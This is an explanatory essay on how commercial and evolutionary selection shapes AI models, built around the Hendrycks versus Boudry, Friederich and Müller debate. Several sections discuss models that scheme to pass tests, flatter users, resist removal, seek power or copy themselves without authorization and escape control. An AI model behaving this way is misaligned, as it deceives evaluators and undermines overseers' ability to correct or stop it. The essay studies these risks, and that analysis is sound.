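# What makes an AI model succeed in commercial markets, and whether those traits are safe

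## What does fitness mean for an AI model?

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer adjusts by training it on text, images and other data. The best known are large language models, which write text and increasingly carry out tasks with other software. Some companies sell access to their models through chat apps and programming interfaces. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Buyers try models, switch between them and drop them. Developers retire old versions, copy what works for rivals, and build each new model partly from the last one. Over time, some behaviours become common among the models in use and others disappear.

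Writers on AI have borrowed the terms "fitness" and "selection" from biology. The *fitness* of a model or trait is the rate at which it passes into later deployed models, relative to its rivals. *Commercial selection* is the combined effect of buyers', users' and developers' choices on which models spread and which go out of service.

Neither definition mentions quality. A model may spread because it does its job well, because people enjoy talking to it, or because its maker has a large sales force. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies evolutionary theory to firms that use AI and distinguishes fitness from performance. Performance covers accuracy, speed and user satisfaction, while fitness is reflected in how often an organisation uses a system, how much computing power it allots to it and how often it invests in updating it. An organisation may hold back its most capable system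 out of concern for safety or control, so a system can perform better than another and still have lower fitness. Similarly, the market may or may not reward alignment, which means that a model acts as its developers and users intend without harming them or others.

### Lewontin's three conditions

*The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) reduces Darwin's theory to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation). Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Offspring resemble their parents (heredity). As long as all three hold, the population evolves.

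Lewontin's original wording of the last condition was slightly stricter, requiring that fitness itself be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains why that is unnecessary. If tall individuals leave more offspring in this generation, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller on average even if height brings no advantage from then on. The AI counterpart would be a habit that won customers one year and persists in successor models after customers stop caring about it.

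The conditions can apply to a software market because they are so abstract. Lewontin doesn't specify a mechanism of inheritance, so cultural transmission counts. Resources don't have to be scarce either. If two bacterial strains grow in more broth than they can use, the one that divides faster still makes up more and more of the population. A young AI market looks similar, since every model in it can gain users while only one gains market share.

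AI models easily meet natural selection's requirement for variation, since they differ in accuracy, price, tone, readiness to refuse a request and the length of task they can finish alone. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects such differences to last because armies, firms and private users will each adapt general models to their own needs. His larger argument is that competition will breed selfish AI systems. There is also little doubt that models differ in fitness, since some gain many users and a string of successors while others soon fall out of use.

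The clearest case of heredity is when a developer starts from an existing model's weights and trains them further. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which passes on behaviour but not weights. Hendrycks also counts it as heredity when a developer trains a model from scratch but reuses an architecture, a dataset or a training environment that worked before. That seems defensible on Godfrey-Smith's criterion, which requires only that parents and offspring resemble each other more than randomly chosen members of the two generations do. Heredity would fail by this criterion if every developer trained on the same data and copied the same methods. A company's new model would then resemble its rivals' old models about as much as its own old ones, and buyers' choice among companies would have little effect on the next generation.

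The theory still applies to the AI market even though people make the choices at nearly every step of this process. Godfrey-Smith regards the distinction between natural and artificial selection as unimportant within biology, where preference and choice drive many cases of selection. Removing models is not enough for evolution, however. When customers abandon a model, the average behaviour of the models in use shifts at once, but the shift carries forward only if developers build the next models from those that remain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* distinguishes a narrow usage, in which selection is one contributor to Darwin's process, from a "capacious" usage that covers the whole repeating cycle. Commercial selection is selection in the narrow sense, so it needs heredity before it can reshape models over several generations.

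### What gets passed on

Customers encounter a model's weights only as part of a product, which also includes a system prompt (standing instructions that a company places ahead of each conversation), tools, an interface and a price. *Units and Levels of Selection*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a replicator as an entity that produces copies, and an interactor as an entity that deals with its environment as a cohesive whole in a way that causes some things to be copied more than others. The AI product is the interactor. Nearly any part of it can serve as the replicator that people copy, with or without the other parts.

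Model weights can be copied exactly, so everyone who downloads an open-weight model has the same model. A derivative, made by further training, merging or compressing a model, inherits much of its parent's structure. A lineage is a model together with its successors and derivatives. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as the entities that evolve. In its scheme, further training, distillation and building the next generation correspond to reproduction, and changes to the architecture, data or training method correspond to mutation.

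Behaviour can also evolve while a model's weights stay fixed. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of twenty agents on the same model. The agents differed only in their system prompts, and the experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one whose prompt was an altered copy of a profitable agent's. This design meets all of Lewontin's conditions, although agents inherit only a short piece of English. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that evolving prompts, or the set-ups that chain them together into agents, can change behaviour even faster than retraining can.

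The model's weights still matter, though. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a repeated game of cooperation and passed successful strategies on to later agents. Cooperation held at around 80 to 90% in populations running on Claude. It started near 70% and declined with GPT-4, and it was frequently below 60% with Gemini. The rule for passing on strategies was the same each time, so predicting whether a prompt or strategy will survive probably requires knowing which model it runs on.

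A training technique can also spread from one lineage to another and from one company to another. *Task Ecologies* reports a small experiment in which selecting models by their behaviour changed the recipe used to train them. Tiny language models trained on program code in Lisp, a language full of nested brackets, and the only inherited trait was the share of the training code that kept its brackets. Models were selected only on whether they predicted correctly bracketed code better than code with its brackets shuffled. Over 25 generations the average share rose from 0.47 to 0.89, although nothing in the training data labelled any code as correct or incorrect.

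Companies also compete to survive, and a company's fate can differ from that of its products and technology. Hendrycks describes the history of web browsers as a case of evolution outside biology. Microsoft's Internet Explorer lost its users and died out, but Microsoft survived and moved to a new browser, Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Looking only at which company won would miss both the end of Internet Explorer's lineage and the spread of a rival's technology into Microsoft's next product.

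Selection can also favor a trait in one unit and disfavor it in another. Lewontin's example is a mutation in the fungus *Aspergillus*. Inside a cell, the mutant particles crowd out the normal ones, but a fungus that carries only mutant particles dies. Similarly, a training shortcut that raises an AI model's test scores could spread from laboratory to laboratory while the models trained with it lose customers.

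### Being used, being copied, being built upon

Fitness is defined in terms of passing into later deployed models, which can happen in several ways. People can use a model. They can copy it by downloading the weights, hosting them elsewhere or imitating its outputs. They can also build on it to make a derivative or a successor.

These three probably favour different traits. Someone choosing an assistant for daily use never sees the licence and may care a great deal about tone. Someone running a model on a private server needs weights that fit the hardware and a licence that permits it. A developer choosing a base model cares about how well it responds to further training, and may not care how it currently behaves, because the developer plans to change that. A closed commercial model can be very widely used without ever being downloaded, while an open-weight model that hardly anyone talks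 to directly may be the ancestor of many others.

Use is also an odd kind of fitness, because it doesn't produce offspring by itself. A popular model that brings in no money, yields no training data and inspires no imitators is like a long-lived animal without young. Use contributes to fitness through the money, data and imitators it brings, and that link can be strong or weak.

Fitness also depends on how quickly a type reproduces, which the number of offspring per individual doesn't measure. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of organism that both split into two, one after a day and the other after two days. Each individual has the same number of offspring, but after ten days one ancestor of the fast type has 1,024 descendants and one of the slow type has 32. A developer who releases a successor every few months has the same kind of advantage over one who does so every two years, even if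 each model has only one successor.

### From a training update to the next model's budget

Hammond and colleagues define selection pressures as forces that shape how systems evolve by influencing how they adapt to the demands of their environment. The most salient one in making today's models, they write, is gradient descent, the procedure at the core of training. The developer's software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect a score, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that improves it, and repeats. In later stages of training, the score is often a reward signal, which makes some responses more likely than others. Hammond and colleagues also describe a different pressure, in which developers and users discard and replace systems based on how they perform after deployment. In 2025, they thought this kind could become more relevant.

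*Task Ecologies* classes training as development, the counterpart of an organism's growth, and reserves the term "selection" for what happens among finished models. This stricter usage is better for thinking about markets. Gradient descent reworks a single set of weights and needs no population of competing variants. Developers can also use it to target a trait fairly directly, because they choose the score it optimizes. Buyers can only accept or reject a finished model with all its traits, so when they choose a model for one trait, they may also spread others that are tied to it and that nobody chose. Biologists call this a correlated response.

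Still, the market does influence training. If a developer bases the reward signal on users' ratings, customers' preferences shape the weights within one training run, without any model first having to fail in the market. This is much faster than waiting for sales figures.

Next, the developer decides which model to release. It may train several candidates, test them, perhaps run an A/B test (a trial that gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results), and then release one. The others never go on sale, so what the developer measures at this stage strongly affects the range of models buyers can choose from.

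Buyers then choose among the available models. The buyer and the user are often different people, as when a company's purchasing department picks a model for thousands of employees, and one may not notice a trait that the other likes. Finally, revenue pays for the researchers and computing power needed to build a successor, so a company whose models sell can make more of the next generation. Harré writes this last stage as a sum of selection between groups and selection within them. A firm can grow relative to other firms while its managers move computing budget from one of its systems to another, so a trait can gain at one level and lose at the other.

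Competition differs from selection pressure, as Hammond and colleagues note, because competition may exist where no adaptation is possible. Two companies that cut prices on models they never alter or replace are competing hard without changing any model's behaviour. Selection can also occur without competition for resources, as it does in Lewontin's bacteria. The pace of adaptation depends on the intensity of selection, which for AI means how quickly users take up or abandon systems and how quickly developers produce or replace them.

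### The Price equation

All of this would remain loose talk without some way to separate what the market does to a trait from what developers do to it. George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, supplied one. For any measurable trait,

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is a model's score on the trait, $w$ is the factor by which its use grows over the period, $\bar{w}$ is the average growth factor, and $\Delta z$ is the difference between a model and its successor. Averages weight each model by its market share. The left-hand side is the change in the average score. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) calls the two terms on the right selection and transmission. Selection here means only the covariance, which is positive if models with more of the trait grow faster. Transmission includes every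 change between a model and its successor.

The derivation starts with a model's share in the next period, which is $qw/\bar{w}$ if its current share is $q$. The new average is therefore the sum of $(qw/\bar{w})(z+\Delta z)$ over all models. Subtracting the old average turns the terms without $\Delta z$ into the covariance term. Gardner scales fitness so that its average is 1, which removes the division by $\bar{w}$.

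In this example with invented numbers, a market consists of two models. Each has a score from 0 to 1 for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

| | Share now | Sycophancy | Growth factor | Share next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Average sycophancy starts at 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32, and the average growth factor is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2. The covariance is the average of $wz$, 0.42, minus the product of the two averages, 0.384, which gives 0.036. Dividing by the average growth factor of 1.2 gives 0.03. If both models stay as they are, average sycophancy rises from 0.32 to 0.35, entirely because customers moved towards B.

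Now suppose that B's developer retrains the successor to lower its flattery to 0.3. The selection term is still +0.03, but the transmission term is 0.4 × 1.5 × (−0.2), divided by 1.2, or −0.10. The average ends at 0.25, below where it began, even though the market rewarded flattery throughout. In this example, any successor below 0.44 would more than offset the effect of customers' choices.

A trend in a trait is poor evidence of what anyone was selecting for. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, also shows this with simulations in which each learner picks up a song style from five members of the previous generation. Songs get simpler along nearly identical curves in three cases: when learners prefer singers with simple songs, when they pick teachers at random but forget details, and when they prefer singers with complicated songs but forget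 so much that songs get simpler anyway. Likewise, finding that newer AI models flatter more or less than older ones would not show whether buyers like flattery.

Market choice and developer redesign are therefore separate terms, and redesign can outweigh choice. The transmission term doesn't measure the developers' goodwill, because the market can also prompt redesign. Suppose that A's developer notices B's growth and retrains A's successor up to 0.4 while B stays at 0.5. The average rises by 0.13, to 0.45. Only 0.03 of that rise is selection. The other 0.10 is transmission, because the equation sorts changes by where they happen, whatever their cause.

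It also doesn't predict anything. Gardner describes it as a mathematical identity, true by definition, and next year's covariance may have the opposite sign. Forecasts need extra assumptions, such as that fitness doesn't depend on rivals' traits and that the environment is reasonably steady. *Task Ecologies* lists these assumptions and acknowledges that they are more plausible for small experimental populations than for commercial markets. Some departures from them, like distillation and the borrowing of techniques, may only speed up the process. Others change its direction: a trait that helps only while it is rare, a market whose demands shift quickly, or engineers who start pursuing a different goal.

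### Three candidate answers

Usefulness is one candidate for the trait with the positive covariance. On this account, the models that spread are those that do buyers' work correctly, quickly and cheaply. Evidence for this would be buyers moving towards more capable models when prices are similar, and leaving when something better appears.

Fitness could also mean winning approval and engagement, where engagement is how often and how long people use a product, measured for example by return visits. On this account, a model spreads by pleasing people and holding their attention. This would often look the same as usefulness, since people tend to like tools that work. But a model can please people without being useful when they can't easily check its answers, or when they enjoy a conversation that does them no good.

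The remaining candidate is autonomy and control of resources. Models that act for longer without supervision, with access to more accounts, tools and money, might displace models that stop to ask. Delegated autonomy is freedom to act without step-by-step approval, granted by a user for the user's own ends. Power-seeking, by contrast, is acquiring resources, access or influence beyond what the assigned task requires. Buyers could strongly favor delegated autonomy and penalize power-seeking whenever they notice it. Whether the two traits would still spread together depends on how closely training has linked them.

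## Would competition breed power-seeking models or tame ones?

Hendrycks argues that competition will lead people to delegate autonomy to AI agents and will make those agents tend to seek power. Critics reply that people have bred animals for thousands of years and have mostly made them tamer. Both sides accept that AI models meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution, but they disagree about which traits evolution favours when people do most of the selecting.

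### From delegation to selfish agents

Hendrycks's argument begins with companies delegating work to AI agents. A company gives an agent routine work, such as writing emails, and checks the results carefully. After months or years without needing to correct anything, it stops checking to save money. Then its instructions become vaguer. After a year of getting good advertisements from detailed descriptions, the company may save more time by telling the agent to plan a whole campaign based on what worked before. Open-ended goals like this give companies a reason to hand agents bank accounts, control of other AIs and the power to hire and fire. A company that holds back loses business to those that don't, so one manager's caution makes little difference.

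The argument so far covers only delegated autonomy, and it depends on little more than agents being cheaper than employees and good enough at the work. The next premise is about the rules agents follow. Suppose one company forbids its agent to break the law, while a rival only tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the law-abiding one can, and it can also break the law undetected, so it earns more whenever doing so is profitable. Hendrycks therefore expects agents with weaker constraints to outperform the others, and companies and governments to adopt them.

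Extra options can't hurt an agent that always knows when to use them, but a real agent will sometimes misjudge, and its owner then faces fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Hendrycks accounts for fines by imagining a rule that lets the agent risk getting caught as long as the fines don't exceed the profits. Whether the extra options help then depends on how often offences are detected and what they cost, which varies considerably between industries.

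The last premise is that selection favours selfish traits. Hendrycks lists several traits that might arise independently in many AI lineages, as eyes did in many groups of animals. Being useful helps a product spread, and so does merely appearing useful. An agent embedded in a company's daily operations is harder to switch off, so it is more likely to stay in service. An agent with more influence and resources can do more for its owner, which encourages others to adopt it. Only this last trait involves power-seeking. Being hard to switch off doesn't require an agent to want anything, since old payroll software stays in service for the same reason.

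Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, soon became strong enough to beat Deep Blue easily, but its makers had much less insight into its decisions. Large language models then developed abilities that nobody had planned, including some dangerous ones. This looks like a correlated response, because developers wanted performance and opacity came with it. Commercial pressure can therefore erode a safety property that nobody wanted to lose. This history is only weak evidence that competition makes models selfish, though, because an opaque model may be docile.

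### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks uses "selfish" in the biological sense, to describe behaviour that increases the propagation of an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. For an AI, that information might be its weights, code or design. Selfish behaviour doesn't require intention. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs knows nothing about genes, but he mates sooner and leaves more cubs of his own. Similarly, an AI that puts people out of work has often behaved selfishly, even if it has no concept of humans. Hendrycks's other examples include an AI so charming that people protest proposals to delete it, a product that makes its users more addicted, and an AI that helps engineers build models that perform better but are harder to interpret.

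This definition is so broad that "selection favours selfish AIs" means little more than "selection favours whatever spreads". The risk lies in spreading at the expense of others, and a trait that spreads may or may not harm people. Hendrycks also distinguishes selfishness from the behaviour people fear most. An agent that hoards power may be less fit than one that spends its resources on creating other agents, and an agent may sacrifice itself to save others that carry similar information. Even proof that AIs will evolve to be selfish in this sense would not show whether they will seek power.

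Evolution also produces cooperation, and Hendrycks considers why that might not protect people. Reciprocity lasts only while each side has something to offer, and people might have little to offer AIs that are far more capable. Kin selection favours helping a relative when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the loss to the helper. AIs would be close kin to one another and hardly related to humans. Competition between groups rewards loyalty inside each group, but a group made up only of AIs would beat a mixed one unless the humans contributed something. These arguments all assume that AIs no longer need people, whereas a model that stays in service only while customers pay for it depends entirely on reciprocity.

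### Wild animals and dogs

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. To show that AIs will evolve, Hendrycks needs only the minimal sense set by Lewontin's three conditions, which dog breeding also meets. But to show that AIs will become selfish, Hendrycks relies on animals such as lions, cuckoos and parasitic flukes, which evolved without anyone choosing among them. These animals are poor evidence of how software will evolve when people guide the selection.

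Selection can also produce something close to the opposite of selfishness, as it did in dogs. Breeders of many varieties kept the meek and obedient animals, and killed aggressive ones or stopped them from reproducing. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans decide which variants reproduce. House cats are at best partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI models are thoroughly domesticated by this criterion. As Boudry and Friederich put it, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and spreading altered copies of itself.

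They borrow their framework from Godfrey-Smith, who in a later book placed evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". A population can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, such as how faithfully offspring copy their parents and how far success depends on an individual's features rather than accident. Bacteria that mutate and divide are near the centre. Empires, which grow without clearly reproducing, are marginal cases, and so are most computer viruses, which copy themselves but don't mutate. AI models are also some distance from the centre. Engineers redesign them in large leaps, and companies borrow from one another, which tangles the lines of descent. Above all, people with foresight guide both the variation and the selection.

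Of these features, only the foresight of the people in charge gives a reason to expect tame models. Companies can copy a harmful technique from each other as quickly as a good one, and large leaps can lead to power-seeking models as well as tame ones.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a similar argument, tracing the drive for dominance to competition for scarce resources. Animals that had to outdo rivals for food and mates evolved pecking orders, and people inherited the taste for wealth and status. On this account, AI lacks that history because it is selected for being useful, and the ability to reason like a human doesn't bring a human desire for power. If so, one source of power-seeking is missing, but there may be others. Boudry and Friederich set aside "instrumental convergence", the argument that an agent with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and gather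 resources because both help it succeed. That argument doesn't depend on evolution, so a history of selection for tameness wouldn't answer it.

Hendrycks had anticipated the distinction between natural and artificial selection and thought it unproductive. In his view, the people supposedly in charge of AI often choose what competition forces them to choose. Selecting an AI because it is competitive can easily be described as natural selection carried out by people. If unselfish models are less fit, other people will build selfish ones.

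This largely answers the charge of ambiguity, but the argument now rests on the claim that market competition rewards selfish AIs even when people do the choosing. Examples from wildlife can't support that claim. Lapdog breeders also compete with one another, and they win by producing friendlier dogs.

Cocker spaniels have floppy ears because breeders like them. Boudry and Friederich think it is technically correct but misleading to say that the spaniels' genes manipulate breeders by building irresistibly cute animals, since the breeders' preference already explains the trait.

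### Aircraft and reactors

History can help show whether competition makes a dangerous technology safer or more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich offer aviation as a counterexample to Hendrycks. Airlines have competed for passengers for decades, and flying has become far safer. They credit a better understanding of the physics, better engineering methods, national and international regulation, and passengers who care about safety. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

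Their other case is nuclear energy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting accidents and waste, although early critics predicted that the race to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards. They also predicted that the race would spread nuclear weapons, and the record on that is more mixed. Civilian programmes sometimes helped military ones early on, but governments also used help with peaceful technology as leverage to keep other states from building weapons.

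These histories refute the idea that competition always makes technology more dangerous, but they don't show that competition made it safer. Boudry and Friederich cite analysts who think nuclear regulation has become so strict that it holds the industry back, which suggests that regulators, not customers, set the standard. Aviation also has unusual advantages, because a crash is public, investigators usually find the cause, and the victims include the airline's own customers. A model that flatters its users, or cheats someone other than its owner, may give the buyer no reason to switch.

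Boudry and Friederich accept that general-purpose AI is harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. Engineers can list the main ways in which a reactor fails, such as loss of coolant, and regulators can address each one, whereas general-purpose AI can fail in ways that nobody has thought of. But they point out that a widely used model also faces many kinds of testing and many demands, and they see no reason why these would together produce a preference for dominance.

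The other difference is that engineers don't fully understand deep-learning models. The paper cites traditional breeding as a precedent. For millennia, breeders changed plants and animals in the directions they wanted without knowing about DNA. This sometimes went wrong, as when a dormant gene became active again and made a variety of potato poisonous. So people can select for traits they want without understanding how those traits arise, but they can also produce something dangerous by accident.

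Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". The safety of a domesticated system depends on what its breeders select for. An army that selects AI systems for lethality has domesticated them, because it has complete control over their reproduction. Breeders produced the American Bully XL by the same means as the lapdog, and these dogs can endanger even their owners.

### Breeders and ecosystems

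In April 2026 two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, took up the dispute in *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Breeder scenarios correspond closely to domestication, and ecosystem scenarios to feral evolution, in which systems copy themselves and compete without human control of their reproduction.

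Tierra is an example of the ecosystem kind. It is a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Without anyone specifying what the programs should be good at, they have produced parasites, parasites of parasites, and arms races between attackers and defenders over many generations. Because Tierra runs in a sealed environment, it shows what unguided digital evolution can do, but not that any commercial system is close to doing the same.

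Müller and colleagues think some current research is getting closer. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests whether the result can do something new and interesting. Because the agents write code, better ones can also improve the system that produces them. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the two sets of programming tasks used as tests, and that performance on them largely determines which agents are used to make new ones. This is still breeding, although the agents now supply much of the variation.

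A stronger objection is that AI developers select for a different kind of trait than breeders did. Farmers chose animals and crops for fur, milk or the size of a stalk, and none of these affects whether people can control the next generation. AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which narrows the gap between humans and AI that makes human control possible. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, warns that breeding made animals easier to control, but selection for intelligence will make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping them. Controllability would then fall as a correlated response to selection for intelligence.

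Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess computers for playing strength for decades, yet machines that far outclass any grandmaster are no harder to control than weak ones. This does show that a system can become more capable without becoming more ambitious. But chess is a poor test, because playing well gives a program no power outside the game. A model selected for office work learns about accounts, permissions and people, which is the knowledge it would need to get round its owner's controls. Whether it would use that knowledge depends on its inclinations, which the argument from cognitive capacity doesn't settle.

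Müller and colleagues also object that domestication suggests a single breeder. They think the spread of open-weight models resembles ecology more than husbandry, because the models are easy to copy and modify, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Boudry, who quotes the passage, points out that medieval farmers had no central plan either. Thousands of them made separate, often unconscious choices, and dogs and crops still came to suit human purposes. Having many selectors with different tastes should also make it less likely that every lineage converges on one dangerous type. But if most buyers want an agent that finishes more work and asks fewer questions, their independent choices will favor the same traits.

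Selection also continues after a model leaves its developer. A company may breed a model for docility, but a platform may then select versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may select versions that are good at attacks. Boudry grants that this could cause serious harm and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive, but attributes the harm to human intentions. Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicating compound. Boudry thinks this only redescribes addiction. The disagreement is mostly about vocabulary, and the choice of term makes little difference to the people harmed.

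Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, takes a similar view of current AI development. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* quotes his observation that selection acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". An AI product may also consist of dozens of specialized models that each run briefly for one task and then stop, leaving no lasting entity that could struggle to survive. Drexler expects selection to favour systems that please humans, and he sees the danger in that. Boudry describes today's models as obedient, helpful and cooperative, but adds that they can be sycophantic.

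### Traits that breeders can't see

People can select only on traits they notice, so a model that had its own aims and understood how its developers choose among candidates could behave well during tests in order to get released. Researchers call this deceptive alignment or scheming. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent with this understanding would try to subvert its own domestication, but they think the objection risks becoming circular. A model can hide selfish aims only if it already has them, and the evolutionary argument was supposed to explain where those aims come from. For selfishness to evolve by Darwinian selection, models would have to become slightly more selfish in each of many generations without ever prompting their designers to select against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

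Concealment can't explain how selfishness first appears, but natural selection doesn't explain how a variant first appears either. In biology, a mutation produces the variant, and selection determines whether it spreads. The first slightly selfish model could result from a badly chosen reward signal, from imitating human writing, or from working out that extra resources help with a task. Concealment would then explain why breeding fails to remove the trait, so the argument isn't circular.

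Boudry and Friederich could answer that training did the damage in such a case and natural selection played only a small part. Their paper does exclude deception that arises without a gradual build-up of selfishness. That classification is reasonable, but their argument then clears natural selection of blame without showing that domestication works.

Testing can select for hidden faults even if the models have no aims. Suppose a developer tests its models, retrains those that misbehave and releases those that pass. Over time, the faults that remain will mostly be ones the tests miss. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models a similar process. Each "belief" in a population of models has a score on an alignment test and a separate true value, which is the effect it would actually have. The study uses evolutionary theory to examine how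 repeated testing can make deceptive beliefs universal in the population. A simulation can show that this mechanism is coherent, but not how strongly it affects commercial models.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that language models only appear to deceive. A moth with deceptive markings on its wings doesn't know what it is doing, yet how common its genes become depends on whether the deception works. But the spread of a deployed language model doesn't depend on deceiving anyone.

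That is hard to reconcile with Boudry's claim that laboratories also invariably respond to apparent deception by retraining models and selecting against it in later releases. If they do, a trait's chance of reaching the next release depends partly on whether anyone detects it. A deceptive habit that escapes notice then has the same kind of advantage as the moth's markings. This doesn't give the model intentions or interests, but selection can favor deceptive traits without them, as it does in the moth.

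Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue in *Reply to Boudry* (PNAS, July 2026) that breeding can go wrong even under full human control, because evaluation of increasingly complex systems will inevitably be "phenotypic". Breeders can judge what a model does but can't see the mechanism behind it, and tests of behaviour are bad at finding rare catastrophic failures. A trade-off between utility and controllability makes this worse, because breeders have a reason to accept less control in exchange for more useful work.

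A hypothetical model that fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses has about a 90% chance of getting through 10,000 independent tests without a failure, but would fail about 10,000 times over a billion uses. A model whose fault appears only when it isn't being tested could pass any number of tests.

Boudry concedes that evaluation will probably be phenotypic, meaning based on a model's behavior rather than its internals, and that this carries some risk. But Boudry argues that all breeding was phenotypic until genetic engineering. Dog breeders did manage without seeing inside the dog, but a rare flaw might appear in only one dog. A developer runs the same weights in millions of conversations, so any flaw in them is present in every conversation at once.

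There is also some evidence that competition is breeding tame models. Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition to release models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools, and that newer models score better on alignment tests. Successful domestication would raise these scores, but so would selection for passing tests. The scores therefore need support from evidence that the models had no chance to adapt to, such as their conduct in ordinary use.

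### If AI systems escape the breeder

The two camps largely agree about feral evolution, in which AI systems would copy themselves and compete for computing power and money. Those that spread fastest and resisted removal would become common. Boudry and Friederich accept Hendrycks's conclusion for that case. They also mention a thought experiment by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which an army deliberately sets up such a contest. Millions of robots fight inside a walled jungle for control of a factory, and the winners program their offspring.

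According to Müller and colleagues, AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, in some cases without explicit instructions or authorization. They claim that this ability makes the ecosystem scenario possible, not that evolution produced it. Feral evolution also requires heritable differences among the copies and many generations beyond human control.

Partial control of AI reproduction may make matters worse. Antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply, and researchers at the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warn that any imperfect control would likewise select most strongly for AIs that escape it. They therefore want central human control that is "absolute and complete". They add that an escaped AI wouldn't need to be intelligent to do damage. The rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects without any intelligence, and an efficient self-copying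 program would eventually divert resources that people need.

Boudry supports a ban on self-replicating agents but expects some to get loose anyway, through accident or malice. On this view, a long arms race would probably follow, but malware writers and security companies have fought for decades without a catastrophe, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and docile AIs could help to hunt the feral ones. The malware comparison is weaker than it looks. Boudry and Friederich themselves treat most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because they don't mutate. Boudry notes that some viruses do alter their own code, but the record comes mostly from programs that can't evolve, so it is weak evidence about how evolving programs would behave.

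*Getting Back to Nature*, a 2019 review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can reduce an organism's ability to thrive in the wild, yet many domesticated populations have gone feral. By analogy, a model bred to wait for instructions might do badly on its own at first, which would slow the development of a feral lineage but not rule it out.

Humans could also lose control of AI evolution to the AIs themselves, rather than to natural selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, which selects among existing models or agents, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models inherit what earlier ones learned. It adds "agent-directed evolution", in which the agents decide how to allocate the search for improvements. Boudry and Friederich expect very advanced AIs to plan their successors in a similar way, and conclude that natural selection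 will matter less as intelligence grows. Even if they are right, this offers people little protection, because AIs that controlled their own breeding would produce successors that suited AIs, much as humans bred dogs to suit humans.

### How much a selector has to notice

The remaining disagreement comes down to who controls reproduction and how well the selectors see what they select. A simple model shows how the two are connected. Suppose models with a harmful trait would grow $1+s$ times as fast as their rivals if nobody noticed it. In each generation, selectors notice the trait in a fraction $d$ of the models that have it and withdraw those models. The trait's relative growth is then $(1-d)(1+s)$, and it spreads only if

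$$s > \frac{d}{1-d}$$

If the trait gives a 10% advantage, selectors can keep it from spreading by catching just over 9% of the models that carry it in each generation. If the trait doubles a model's growth, they have to catch more than half.

Hendrycks in effect argues that $s$ is large, because weak constraints make agents more competitive, and that $d$ will shrink as companies cut back on oversight. Boudry and Friederich think $s$ is probably negative for selfish traits, because buyers and regulators dislike them. If so, those traits decline even if nobody checks for them. Müller and colleagues worry mainly about $d$, which may be close to zero for rare failures. It also won't stay constant if some variants are harder to detect than others, because the harder-to-detect variants survive.

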